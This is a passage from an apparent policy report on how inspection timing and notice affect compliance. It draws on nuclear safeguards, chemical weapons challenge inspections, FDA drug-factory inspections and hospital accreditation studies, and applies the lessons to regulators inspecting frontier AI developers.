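The comparison with the guard is weaker in other respects. In the model, a breakdown is public and ends the project, but an AI agent could cause harm inside a company without outsiders hearing of it, and the company would carry on. The employer in the model also dismisses a worker who fails one inspection, whereas a regulator would be unlikely to close a frontier developer for that. Finally, the argument for random timing depends on neglect leading to breakdowns fairly soon, so it is stronger for frequent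 failures, such as unreviewed alarms, than for a catastrophe that might follow only after years of neglect. For rare catastrophes, the better argument for surprise is the simpler one that advance notice gives a developer time to hide evidence.

### Combining random visits with regular reviews

A regulator may also inspect to learn something, such as whether a product is safe enough to stay on sale. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) includes this purpose alongside deterrence. In its model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random over time. The firm can make high quality more likely through effort that outsiders can't see. It earns more when the public believes its quality is high, and the regulator can pay for an inspection that reveals the firm's quality to everyone. There are no fines, so the firm makes an effort only to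 protect its reputation.

If the regulator cares only about effort, it should inspect at random, with the same chance of a visit at every moment. The firm then always has the same reason to make an effort, and the regulator wastes no money on making the threat stronger at one moment than at another. If the regulator mainly wants information, it should inspect at fixed intervals. A random visit might come the day after the last one, when quality has had no time to change and there is almost nothing to learn.

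A regulator that wants both should combine random and regular inspections. After each inspection, the firm gets a fixed period without inspections. When that period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the others in a pool, from which it draws at random. A regulator could run this system with two lists of firms. Varas and colleagues cite restaurant hygiene checks as an example of random inspection, and the aircraft checks that American rules require every 400 to 600 flight hours as an example of regular inspection.

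A firm still has a reason to make an effort during the holiday, because a product it neglects then may still be bad when the inspector returns. This reason is weaker for problems the firm can fix quickly. American nursing homes get no warning of their inspections but can roughly guess the timing. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that these homes made less effort after an inspection, when another was unlikely, and more as the next one approached. Patients' survival followed the same pattern.

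The skill of an AI developer's safety team changes slowly, so a holiday from inspections would do little harm there. Permissions and the staffing of alarm reviews can change within a day, so inspectors should allow no holiday for these. Inspectors would also have a strong reason to want information, since they are still learning what the risks are and a new model can make last year's findings obsolete. That supports regular reviews, with an extra one when a much more capable model arrives. Charnock and colleagues suggest a similar combination, with periodic reviews to give a baseline and reviews triggered by events to deal with changes in risk.

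Reputation might not discipline a frontier developer as it does the firm in the model. Customers might keep using the best model after a bad safety report, especially if the report concerned internal deployment rather than the product they buy. Inspectors might also be unable to publish their findings. In either case, the developer would have less reason to make an effort between visits, and the regulator would need fines or the power to restrict the developer's work.

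Regulators also often depend on companies to report their own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a regulator that wants a firm both to obey the rules and to admit any breach. They find that inspections at fixed intervals produce the most compliance. A firm that reports no breach pays no fine, but faces the largest possible fine if an inspection shows that it lied. For an AI developer that must report safety incidents, this would mean regular checks of its reports against internal records it can't edit.

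## What have nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors learned?

In the inspection games, inspectors get in, and any violation they find is penalized. Arms control inspectors can't count on access or penalties. They work on the territory of governments that have armies and secrets to protect, and no court can send police with them. Their experience is therefore the hardest test so far of how notice periods, refusal and managed access work in practice.

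### Checking a country's nuclear accounts

Nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material. Safeguards are largely bookkeeping. The state gives the agency a list of its nuclear material and reports every change. Inspectors compare these reports with each plant's records. They then check the records against the material, which they count, sample and measure. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits, so inspectors don't have to measure everything again.

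IAEA's *INFCIRC/153 (Corrected)*, the model for these agreements, shows how carefully governments limited the inspectors. Routine inspections must stay at the minimum that works. A reactor may receive at most 50 days of one inspector's work a year. For a plant that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5%, the yearly limit is

30 × √*E* days,

where *E* is the plant's stock or annual throughput, whichever is greater, in "effective kilograms" (for plutonium, simply its weight). The limit never falls below 450 days. With 900 kilograms of plutonium it is 900 days, and with 3,600 kilograms it is 1,800, so four times the plutonium brings at most twice the inspection.

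In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites, or a little over two per site. Nuclear Engineering International reported similar totals for 2023, when inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field. These figures combine every kind of visit, so they don't show how many were unannounced.

### Routine, surprise and special access

The agency's rights of access form a rough ladder, from checking declared material to demanding entry somewhere new.

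| Kind of access | Warning | What inspectors may see | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection | A week, or 24 hours for the most sensitive material | Agreed strategic points and accounting records | Most inspections |
| Unannounced routine inspection | None | The same | A random portion of routine inspections |
| Short-notice random inspection | Short, at a random time | Material the operator has already declared | Mainly fuel fabrication plants |
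| Limited-frequency unannounced access | About two hours between request and entry | The centrifuge halls of enrichment plants | Roughly 4 to 12 visits a year, depending on the plant's size |
| Complementary access | 24 hours, or two on a site that inspectors are already visiting | Other parts of declared sites, and places the agency names | Much rarer than routine inspections |
| Special inspection | Follows consultation with the state | Extra places or information, in agreement with the state | Romania invited one in 1992; North Korea refused one in 1993 |

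States know a good deal in advance about even unannounced inspections. Under the model agreement, the IAEA must take account of the plant's operating plans and, where practicable, tell the state in which general periods to expect inspections. The state also approves each inspector by name beforehand, issues the visas and may send an escort. In 2023 Iran used its power to approve inspectors to exclude several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists. An AI inspectorate that let developers approve its staff could lose its best people in the same way, and it would have fewer experts to replace them.

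Short-notice random inspections are designed for plants where material constantly arrives and leaves. An operator who learned of a visit could adjust the books before the inspectors arrived. The IAEA's glossary describes a remedy called a mailbox declaration. For example, the operator of a fuel fabrication plant might report its receipts, material in process, products and shipments to a secure electronic mailbox every day. The operator can still lie, but it has to do so before it knows whether anyone will check, and inspectors who turn up at random can compare the declaration with what is in the plant.

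A frontier developer could do something similar by filing a daily list of its training runs and its AI agents' permissions. Advance notice of an inspection would then be less useful to the developer, though it might still use the time to make its computers match the list.

Enrichment plants posed another difficulty because what inspectors most needed to see was secret. The same centrifuges can make fuel for power stations or material for bombs, depending partly on how the operator connects them. Their design is valuable to competitors and to anyone who wants a bomb. In the early 1980s, the countries that owned the technology worked out a compromise with the IAEA and its European counterpart. Inspectors may ask to enter the centrifuge halls without advance notice, but only a few times a year, and the operator has about two hours to prepare before letting them in.

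Two hours' notice gives operators enough time to cover sensitive equipment but far too little to reconnect the pipes and remove the traces of illicit enrichment. Limiting the number of visits also protects the secrets, and the few visits allowed are still effective because their timing is random.

Complementary access goes further than any of these because inspectors can visit places where the state has declared no nuclear material. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021) says it is meant to confirm that a place holds no undeclared material and to resolve questions or inconsistencies in a state's declarations. The Congressional Research Service (2017) notes that the agency can name any location. Inspectors may look around, measure radiation, examine certain records and swab surfaces for microscopic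 particles. But they have to state their reasons in writing, and the protocol forbids them to use this access to mechanically check everything a state has declared.

The right also depends on the Additional Protocol, which some states have not adopted. According to 2024 figures reproduced in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had the protocol in force. The agency could conclude for only 75 of those 137 that all nuclear material, declared or not, remained in peaceful use. For another 61, it could conclude this only for declared material.

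### Iraq: the other buildings

Before 1991, Iraq passed its nuclear inspections. About twice a year, inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad and found the declared reactor fuel where it should have been. In other buildings on the same site, Iraqi scientists were working on enriching uranium for a bomb. Routine inspectors had no right to enter those buildings, so arriving unannounced would have made little difference.

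After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in the country. In June 1991 they went to a military base where they expected to find enrichment equipment, and soldiers kept them out. Days later, at another site, inspectors photographed trucks driving away with the equipment while soldiers fired warning shots. In September a team in Baghdad seized documents about weapon design. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

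These inspections were very different from the visits to Tuwaitha, and they exposed most of the programme within months. Surprise was only part of the reason. The inspectors also knew where to look from satellite images and defectors, the equipment was too heavy to move discreetly, and Iraq was under sanctions and threatened with further bombing. Even so, Iraq withheld important information until 1995, when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had overseen the weapons programmes, defected and the government suddenly produced a large store of documents.

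The IAEA concluded that it could no longer concentrate on what states declared. It found that existing agreements allowed some ways of looking harder for undeclared work, but others required new legal authority, which the Additional Protocol of 1997 supplied. Outside testing of AI models is now roughly where nuclear safeguards were before 1991, because it mostly covers what a developer presents for release.

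### North Korea: a refusal

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in 1992. The government declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on a single occasion in 1990. But chemical analysis of samples that inspectors took at the plant suggested that the plutonium and the waste came from several rounds of separation, so the country might have more plutonium than it admitted. American satellite images showed two places near the plant that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste.

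Analysing the waste could have settled how much plutonium North Korea had made. In February 1993 the IAEA asked for a special inspection of both places. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to the nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which only called on it to reconsider.

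A year and a half later the United States negotiated a freeze of North Korea's plutonium programme. The deal postponed the disputed inspection for years, and the inspection never took place. North Korea expelled the inspectors in 2002, left the treaty in 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

The inspectors did their job well in North Korea using announced visits, and found a contradiction that the government apparently hadn't realised they could detect. A little notice wouldn't have ruined the special inspection either, since nobody can quickly remove years of buried radioactive waste without leaving traces. But the agency lacked a penalty that North Korea feared more than the inspection.

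The refusal still strengthened suspicion, because a state with nothing to hide at the two sites could have cleared its name, perhaps under managed access. But it left the amount of plutonium unknown. If the only penalty for refusing an inspection were some bad publicity, a frontier developer with something serious to hide would probably refuse.

### Iran: losing access

Iran applied the Additional Protocol from January 2016 until February 2021, when it stopped after almost three years of American sanctions, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In that period, inspectors used complementary access to visit three places that Iran had never declared as nuclear sites, one in 2019 and two in 2020, according to an IAEA (2025) report. The protocol provides for access on 24 hours' notice, but the two visits in 2020 were delayed for months because Iran refused to let inspectors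 in.

Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, told the agency's board that inspectors had found man-made uranium particles at all three sites despite the delay. Such particles are extremely hard to clean away, so inspectors could still find them even though Iran had long notice. But the inspectors could not make Iran explain the particles, and the agency was still asking for an explanation in mid-2025.

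Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Inspections then stopped completely, Grossi said in an IAEA (2025) statement that September. He had just signed an agreement in Cairo on how to resume them. Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities by November, according to another IAEA (2025) statement. But Iran declared the Cairo agreement void and had taken no steps to carry it out, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. The United States and Israel struck Iran again in February 2026.

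In late 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the IAEA's only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which had not been bombed. Nobody had inspected the bombed sites for almost a year and a half.

Before the strikes, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If Iran enriched it further, it could be enough for up to ten bombs. The UN nuclear agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. The agency doesn't know the exact location of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors were due to visit on the day the bombing began.

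Iran blames the attacks for the lack of inspections. It told the IAEA that it could not discuss inspections while the American president was threatening its nuclear facilities. Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) reports the Iranian ambassador's argument that holding Iran responsible reverses cause and effect. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling and cited Grossi as saying that no technical obstacle remained. The IAEA (2025) holds that a state may not suspend safeguards under any circumstances.

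Iran has an obvious motive to hide the uranium, but its fear of being targeted isn't absurd, since an attacker could use an inspection report to find the material. According to the Associated Press, Iran also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep its findings confidential. Inspectors have lost trust this way before. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

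Frontier developers would worry about leaks to competitors and hackers rather than about being bombed, but they could be similarly reluctant to cooperate. If inspectors can't keep what they learn secure, even honest developers have a reason to keep them out.

### The chemical weapons challenge inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for routine inspections of declared sites and challenge inspections of any site a member suspects. Members should first try to settle doubts by asking the suspected state questions, which it must answer within ten days, but a member may skip this step and request a challenge inspection.

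An inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it. Under the more usual arrangement, where a council has to approve an action, a suspected state could escape inspection by persuading enough allies to abstain.

The element of surprise is weaker, because the rules allow delay at each stage if the inspected state disputes the perimeter, the boundary of the area under inspection. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a Bureau of Industry and Security guide for American companies, sets out the longest permitted timeline. For an undeclared site and the minimum 12 hours' notice, the timeline is as follows.

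| Hours after notice | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The inspected state learns which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | Inspectors arrive at the airport or other point of entry |
| 24 | The state must start recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 48 | Inspectors reach the perimeter and watch the exits themselves |
| 120 | Inspectors must get access inside |
| 204 | The inspection ends |

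A state can have five days' warning before inspectors enter. In the United States, the company may also refuse consent, and the government then has to seek a criminal warrant.

The treaty tries to make up for this by letting inspectors monitor the site while the two sides are still negotiating. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, inspectors can photograph and log traffic at the exits, check departing vehicles under managed access, and take air, soil and wastewater samples around the perimeter. These measures suit a factory, where production equipment is bulky and chemicals soak into the ground.

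The rules for monitoring exits from chemical sites have gaps. Nobody has to record the traffic for the first 24 hours, and the inspected state does the recording for up to another day. Inspectors are never allowed to search people or private cars leaving the site, so a chemist could carry out a notebook. The gap would be much larger at an AI developer, because engineers can delete logs or send model weights elsewhere without anything passing through the gate.

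Once inside, inspectors negotiate what they may see. The inspected state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, admit only one inspector to part of the site. It may ask inspectors to choose a random share of the buildings to visit instead of seeing them all. It may limit chemical analysis to checking whether a sample contains substances on the treaty's lists. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion some other way, perhaps by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

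Logging off the computers would defeat the purpose of inspecting an AI company, but the restricted chemical analysis is a promising model. The inspectors learn whether a banned substance is present but nothing about the factory's other recipes. Similarly, an inspector at an AI company could learn whether anybody had switched off the monitoring of AI agents, without reading the code those agents were writing.

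### Why has nobody demanded one?

No challenge inspection had taken place when the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote its guide in 2006, and none has since, although members have had reasons to request one. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking the treaty in the treaty's early years but never requested an inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and its forces later used chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the US-led coalition should have demanded an inspection instead of launching airstrikes in April 2018. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, 45 members put formal questions to Russia in 2021 but did not demand an inspection.

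A state that accuses another takes several risks. The evidence it must hand over may expose a spy or reveal what its satellites can see. If the inspectors find nothing, perhaps because the accused state used the five days to hide the evidence, that state can claim innocence and the accuser looks foolish or dishonest. The Executive Council then reviews whether the request was an abuse, and may consider making the accuser pay some of the cost. The accused state can also demand an inspection in return.

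Governments also want to protect their own secrets. The United States proposed very intrusive inspections in the 1980s, then became reluctant to open its own military sites. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such exception. Reserving a right to refuse weakens a country's position when it insists on inspecting another country's bases.

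Milder options were also often available. In Syria, the treaty organisation set up a fact-finding mission in 2014 and later a team to identify those responsible for attacks. Both could work for years, whereas a challenge inspection lasts at most 84 hours and covers one site.

### Does an unused right deter?

The optimistic reading is that challenge inspections deter violations without being used. A government considering a secret weapons plant knows that inspectors could demand to see it, and so doesn't build one. If deterrence worked perfectly, nobody would ever need an inspection, and the record would be as empty as it is now. The empty record alone is therefore not evidence against deterrence.

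The cases in which members strongly suspected a breach are better evidence, and they favour the pessimistic reading. If states were saving the right to request an inspection for serious violations, a member should have used it against Syria. After nearly 30 years without a request, a government, at least one with powerful allies, would reasonably put the chance of an inspection (*p* in the earlier worked example) close to zero, and no improvement in the inspectors' skill can make up for that.

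The right to demand access may still discourage a weak state with many enemies, and it gives governments a reason to prepare their companies for inspection, as the American guide does. A suspected state might also answer questions more carefully because a demand for access could follow. But there is little direct evidence for any of these effects, and the right failed to deter at least one determined violator, Syria.

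The IAEA has likewise made little use of special inspections, but its inspectors routinely use complementary access. Both can give inspectors access to undeclared places. But complementary access needs no accusation from a rival state, and the agency may request it just to confirm that nothing is there. A special inspection, like a chemical challenge inspection, publicly signals serious suspicion, so requesting or refusing one becomes a diplomatic event.

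Proposals for AI treaties modelled on these regimes therefore shouldn't reserve intrusive access for emergencies. If an inspectorate regularly chose a few developers at random for such visits, it could visit a suspect without having to accuse it.

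## Do surprise visits find more in food plants, drug factories and hospitals?

Governments can order factories and hospitals to admit inspectors, which arms control inspectors usually can't do. They also inspect thousands of these sites every year, so researchers can compare what inspectors find with and without notice. Inspectors seem to find much more in Indian drug factories when they arrive unannounced, but a randomised trial in Danish hospitals detected no difference between announced and unannounced inspections.

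### Food plants that passed their audits

Government food inspectors usually arrive unannounced, and European Union law requires this unless there is a good reason to give notice. Many supermarkets and food manufacturers also want their suppliers to pass a private audit, but the supplier usually hires the auditor and knows the date.

In 2008 a private auditor rated a Peanut Corporation of America plant in Georgia "superior". Within a year, salmonella in the company's products had made more than 700 people ill and may have contributed to nine deaths. The company's own tests had found salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and it had shipped some of the products anyway.

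More surprise visits might not have exposed this. State inspectors had visited the plant repeatedly and recorded mostly minor faults. The evidence was in the company's test results, which it didn't have to show them. Federal investigators obtained those results only during the outbreak, using powers from a bioterrorism law. Georgia then required food companies to report a positive test within 24 hours.

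A surprise visit would have helped even less at Jensen Farms, a melon grower in Colorado. In July 2011 an auditor gave its packing plant 96% and rated it "superior". Six days later, the first victim fell ill in a listeria outbreak that infected 147 people and killed 33. The auditor had noticed that the plant washed its melons without disinfectant, but the audit's rules didn't require disinfectant, so he deducted no points and would have deducted none on an unannounced visit either.

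These two cases are famous because they ended so badly, so we can't tell from them how often announced audits miss serious problems. Direct comparisons of announced and unannounced food audits are rare, but the industry has moved towards unannounced audits anyway. The Global Food Safety Initiative, which sets requirements for private audit schemes, now expects at least one unannounced audit every three years. If a scheme does only this minimum, a plant that has just had its unannounced audit can relax for a while, as the inspected party in the inspection games can by counting visits.

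Inspection results also depend on the inspector's schedule, whether or not the visit is announced. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2020) analysed thousands of food safety inspections in the United States. Inspectors cited more violations if the previous place they had visited was in bad condition. They cited about 3% fewer with each additional inspection during the day, and fewer still when a visit was likely to run past their usual finishing time. A plant could therefore get a better report just because it was inspected late in the day. Any comparison of announced and unannounced visits has to account for how tired the inspectors were.

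Surprise also achieves little if inspectors rarely come. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) averaged 917 inspections of foreign food plants a year from 2018 to 2023, less than 5% of a target of 19,200, according to Flynn (2026) in *Today's Topic*. *Foreign Food Safety Inspections Hit Historic Low After Trump Cuts* (Waldman and Roberts, 2025) found that the number in 2025 was the lowest since 2011, apart from the pandemic years. Current and former officials blamed staff cuts.

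### Twelve weeks' notice abroad, almost none at home

The FDA also inspects the factories that make drugs for the American market, more than half of which are overseas. It held them all to the same standards, but its inspections in the United States were almost always unannounced, while foreign factories got up to 12 weeks' notice, according to GAO's *FDA Should Take Additional Steps to Improve Its Foreign Inspection Program* (2022). GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.

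No law required this notice, according to *FDA announces expanded use of unannounced inspections at foreign manufacturing facilities*, a page by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The FDA gave it largely for practical reasons. Investigators based in the United States could need months to get visas and arrange travel. Staff at the FDA's offices in China and India could visit at short notice, but GAO reported in 2019 that they took part in only 27% of inspections in China and 10% in India.

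Foreign factories had another advantage, because they often supplied the translator. Even an investigator who asked unexpected questions might hear the answers through someone the factory had chosen. The FDA planned to test independent interpreters in China, but by May 2024 it had postponed this to concentrate on unannounced inspections.

The agency had already tried giving less notice. From January 2014 to August 2015, it told Indian factories about inspections no more than one business day ahead. It then ended the experiment, partly because it had no adequate protocol or criteria for judging the results. Until June 2020, it did not systematically record which foreign inspections were unannounced.

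In March 2022 the FDA began a better-designed pilot in India and China, described in GAO's *FDA Should Implement Strategies to Retain Its Inspection Workforce* (2024). The FDA aimed to compare the costs and findings of about 250 unannounced inspections with those of about 250 inspections given at least eight weeks' notice. It counted inspections with up to 72 hours' notice as unannounced. By May 2024 it had started 94 unannounced inspections in India and 16 in China, and it expected the full evaluation to take several more years.

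Some of the difficulties were practical. Investigators arrived at one factory that had gone out of business and at another that said it wasn't ready, and twice they found another country's regulator already there. For safety, the FDA sent two investigators to each unannounced inspection instead of the usual one, which made these inspections more expensive. It was also short of staff, with four of its seven investigator posts in India and seven of its nine in China vacant in June 2024.

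Some factories also had time to react while investigators waited at the gate. An FDA official explained in RAPS's *Unannounced FDA inspections have started in India, not China* that these factories were in special economic zones where visitors needed an escort, so investigators had to wait for somebody from the company to fetch them.

### Surprise or a riskier choice of factories?

An agency that sends its surprise inspections to the factories it suspects most will find more problems even if the surprise makes no difference. FDA figures show how large such an effect can be. In fiscal year 2019, 13% of the agency's drug inspections ended in "official action indicated", the worst of its three classifications, which means the faults are serious enough to justify regulatory action. In fiscal year 2021 the share was 30%. The number of such results had not risen, but the agency had cut back on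 routine visits during the pandemic, so a larger share of its inspections followed up complaints or other warning signs.

Comparing the same factory with and without notice removes much of this problem. George Ball (2025), in *Testimony Before the United States Senate Special Committee on Aging*, described a working paper that does this for Indian factories in the FDA's pilot. The odds of the worst classification were nearly 250% higher in unannounced inspections than in inspections of the same factories before the pilot, when they received long notice.

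A 250% increase in the odds makes them about three and a half times as high, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If 13% of announced inspections ended in the worst classification, for example, the odds would be 13 to 87. Multiplying them by 3.5 gives about 46 to 87, so the probability would rise to about 34%, which is still a very large increase.

The announced inspections came first, which weakens the comparison. The FDA inspected Indian drug factories 305 times in fiscal year 2019 but only nine times in 2021, so standards may have slipped before the pilot began. The second investigator may also have spotted things that one would have missed, and the FDA may have put some factories into the pilot because they had recently got worse. But by 2023 the agency's overall share of worst classifications was back to about its pre-pandemic level, which makes a general decline a less likely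 explanation. The difference is so large that surprise probably accounts for a good part of it, but comparing announced and unannounced inspections from the same period would be more convincing.

The Association for Accessible Medicines, which represents generic drug manufacturers, says announced inspections are effective and ensure that the right records and staff are available. When the FDA inspects a factory before approving a drug, advance notice also lets investigators see the drug being made. The association points out that in 2017 Congress required the FDA to announce its routine inspections of medical device factories, having concluded that more openness about timing would improve them. It also argues that breaking a manufacturing rule does not necessarily make the drug defective, so more violations need not mean more dangerous medicines.

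The need to see a drug in production is a good reason to announce some inspections. The argument about records and staff is less convincing for routine inspections, since American factories have long handled those without notice. AAM itself supports more unannounced foreign inspections "where appropriate".

AAM has a stronger objection to using reports of patients' bad reactions to compare drug quality. The FDA's database contains duplicates, and patients can fall ill for reasons unrelated to the drug. In a separate analysis of such reports, Ball and his colleagues found more serious reactions linked to Indian factories with announced inspections than to similar American factories with unannounced ones. Ball replies that random flaws in the data would not produce such a strong pattern. But the factories also differ in country, so this analysis is weak evidence about the effect of notice.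 The comparison of inspection results within the same Indian factories doesn't depend on these reports.

In May 2025, long before the pilot's full evaluation was due, the FDA announced that it would make more unannounced inspections of foreign factories. It said it found serious deficiencies abroad more than twice as often as at home, even though foreign companies had weeks to prepare. Announced inspections can therefore still find many problems, but this comparison doesn't measure how much more the agency would have found without notice.

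In August 2026, two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, published figures for the agency's offices in India and China in *Investing in FDA's Inspectional Enterprise*. The table adds approximate numbers calculated from their percentages.

| Office and fiscal year | Inspections | Share unannounced | Unannounced | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 47% | 65 | 74 |
| India, 2026 (part of the year) | 76 | 87% | 66 | 10 |
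| China, 2025 | 192 | 19% | 36 | 156 |
| China, 2026 (part of the year) | 114 | 61% | 70 | 44 |

In China the number of unannounced inspections nearly doubled. In India the number had barely changed by the time of the report, and their share of all inspections rose mainly because the office had made so few announced ones. Miller and Zeta give no figures on what the inspectors found. With only about ten announced inspections left in India, the FDA is also losing the comparison group it would need to measure the effect of surprise.

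The health department's inspector general found in an audit, reported in Pink Sheet's *HHS OIG*, that the FDA had stopped using poor inspection history as a criterion for choosing which factories to inspect unannounced. This might make announced and unannounced inspections easier to compare, but it could also mean fewer surprise visits to the factories with the most problems to hide.

### The randomised trial in Danish hospitals

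Hospitals in many countries undergo accreditation, in which outside experts, called surveyors, check them against published standards. Denmark used to announce these surveys. Doctors complained that preparing for them took time away from patients, so in 2014 the accreditation institute decided to test unannounced surveys. Researchers at two Danish universities worked with it on a trial.

For *Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (2017), Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues invited all 30 of the country's public hospitals to take part, and 23 did. They randomly assigned 12 to an unannounced survey and 11 to an announced one. Every hospital received a date for a meeting between its managers and the surveyors, and was led to expect the survey in the two days before that meeting. The surveyors visited the unannounced group about three months early.

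Nine trained surveyors worked in randomly chosen pairs of a doctor and a nurse. They used the same method in every hospital, following the care of patients through it and rating each department they visited on 113 indicators covering hospital organisation, coordination of care and patient safety. The trial produced 16,202 usable ratings, about 700 per hospital.

The researchers expected the surveyors to find problems in 5% of ratings with notice and 10% without. The actual figures were 3.5% and 4.0%, a difference that could easily have arisen by chance. The researchers also looked separately at eight safety standards that a hospital could lose its full accreditation for failing. All the hospitals met two of them perfectly, and on the other six there was no significant difference between visits with and without notice.

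The trial is good evidence against the large effect the researchers expected. A smaller effect is still possible, because the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.3 points fewer problems in the unannounced group to 2.5 points more. The announced group had so few problems that 2.5 points more would be an increase of about 70%. The trial also had less power to detect a difference than intended, because ratings from the same hospital were much more alike than the researchers had assumed when planning it.

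A more important limitation is that the hospitals had little reason to game the survey, because the results stayed private and could not affect accreditation. Ehlers and colleagues acknowledge that managers who knew the date may not have prepared, although the researchers could not confirm this. If the managers did not prepare, the trial compared two groups of unprepared hospitals. An Indian drug factory, by contrast, can lose access to the American market after a bad inspection.

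The trial does answer one practical objection to surprise visits. The surveyors reported no difficulty finding the data or staff they needed at the unannounced hospitals, and managers and staff reacted positively.

### Preparing for a survey and behaving well during it

Hospitals prepare when accreditation is at stake. *The impact of hospital accreditation on quality measures* (Devkaran and O'Farrell, 2015) tracked 27 measures for four years at a private hospital in Abu Dhabi that was surveyed in December 2009. In the year before the survey, 20 measures rose significantly. Immediately after it, seven dropped significantly and two improved. The trend became significantly worse in 13.

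Much of the improvement lasted, which suggests the hospital wasn't only putting on a show. Performance was still around 90% three years later, about 20 percentage points above where it had started. Some of the worsening in trends was also unavoidable, because the earlier gains were too fast to continue for long. The share of patients whose pain staff properly reassessed, for instance, rose by about seven percentage points a month before the survey. With only one hospital and no comparison group, the study can't show how much of the lasting gain came from accreditation. But it suggests that an organisation can learn while preparing for an announced survey, and an inspectorate that stopped giving notice would lose part of that benefit.

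Surprise doesn't stop people from changing their behaviour once the surveyors arrive. The Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, has made unannounced surveys since 2006. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) covered older patients at almost 2,000 hospitals. Of those admitted during the week of a survey, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in the three weeks before or after it. Adjusted for differences between patients, the gap was 0.12 percentage points, or about one fewer death for every 830 admissions during survey weeks.

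The fall was larger at major teaching hospitals, from 6.4% to 5.9%. The hospitals didn't know the date, so they could not have prepared for that week. Staff probably took more care while the surveyors were in the building, although the study doesn't identify what they did differently. The surveyors therefore saw a slightly safer hospital than patients normally experience. The gap also suggests that the threat of a surprise survey doesn't keep hospitals at their best all year.

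Australia has nevertheless required short-notice assessments of its public and private hospitals since July 2023, following a trial in 2017. Scanlan, Flenady and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Short-Notice Accreditation Assessment on Hospitals' Patient Safety*, give 48 hours as an example of short notice. They list tricks that hospitals can use when they know the date, such as putting their most compliant staff on duty or arranging the timetable to keep surveyors away from weak areas. Giving 48 hours' notice leaves less time for this, but may be enough to change who is working.

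Ehlers and colleagues report that an earlier Australian pilot suggested more organisations would fail a short-notice assessment than had failed their previous survey. Scanlan and colleagues still consider the evidence limited. They are studying two Queensland hospitals before and after their first short-notice assessment, but without a comparison hospital, so their results may not settle the question either.

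Announced visits can work when people have no wish to deceive. Danish family doctors had a year's notice of their accreditation visits between 2016 and 2018, and the surveyors' policy was to believe what they heard unless they had a reason not to. For *The survey visit as a key evaluative event in accreditation*, Due, Thorsen and Kousgaard (2021) interviewed staff at 11 clinics and most of the surveyors who visited them. Most staff tried to give an honest picture. The few who misled the surveyors did so about standards they thought excessive, and this was hard to detect. Of the clinics in the programme, 99% passed. Open conversation mainly helped the surveyors find honest misunderstandings of the standards.

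### Finding more problems or preventing them

These results are compatible because surprise matters most when an organisation has problems, a strong reason to hide them and enough notice to do so. Some Indian drug factories probably met all these conditions. The Danish hospitals had few problems and nothing to gain from hiding them. Jensen Farms was hiding nothing, and its auditor wrote down the fault but did not count it against the farm.

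The studies also measure different things. The Danish trial and Ball's comparison tested whether inspectors find more on the day. Barnett and colleagues measured patient deaths, which depend on what staff do and are much harder to fake than a completed form. None of the studies directly tests the other main argument for surprise, that organisations will behave better all year if an inspector could arrive at any time. The Danish hospitals could not have changed in this way because they had never had an unannounced survey and didn't expect one.

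If surprise inspections do improve everyday conduct, the number of problems they find will be a misleading measure of their success. The first ones should find many, because organisations are used to having notice. Later ones should find fewer as those organisations improve, but the number would also fall if the organisations only got better at hiding problems. To tell the difference, an inspectorate needs evidence from outside its own visits, such as laboratory tests of drugs bought in shops.

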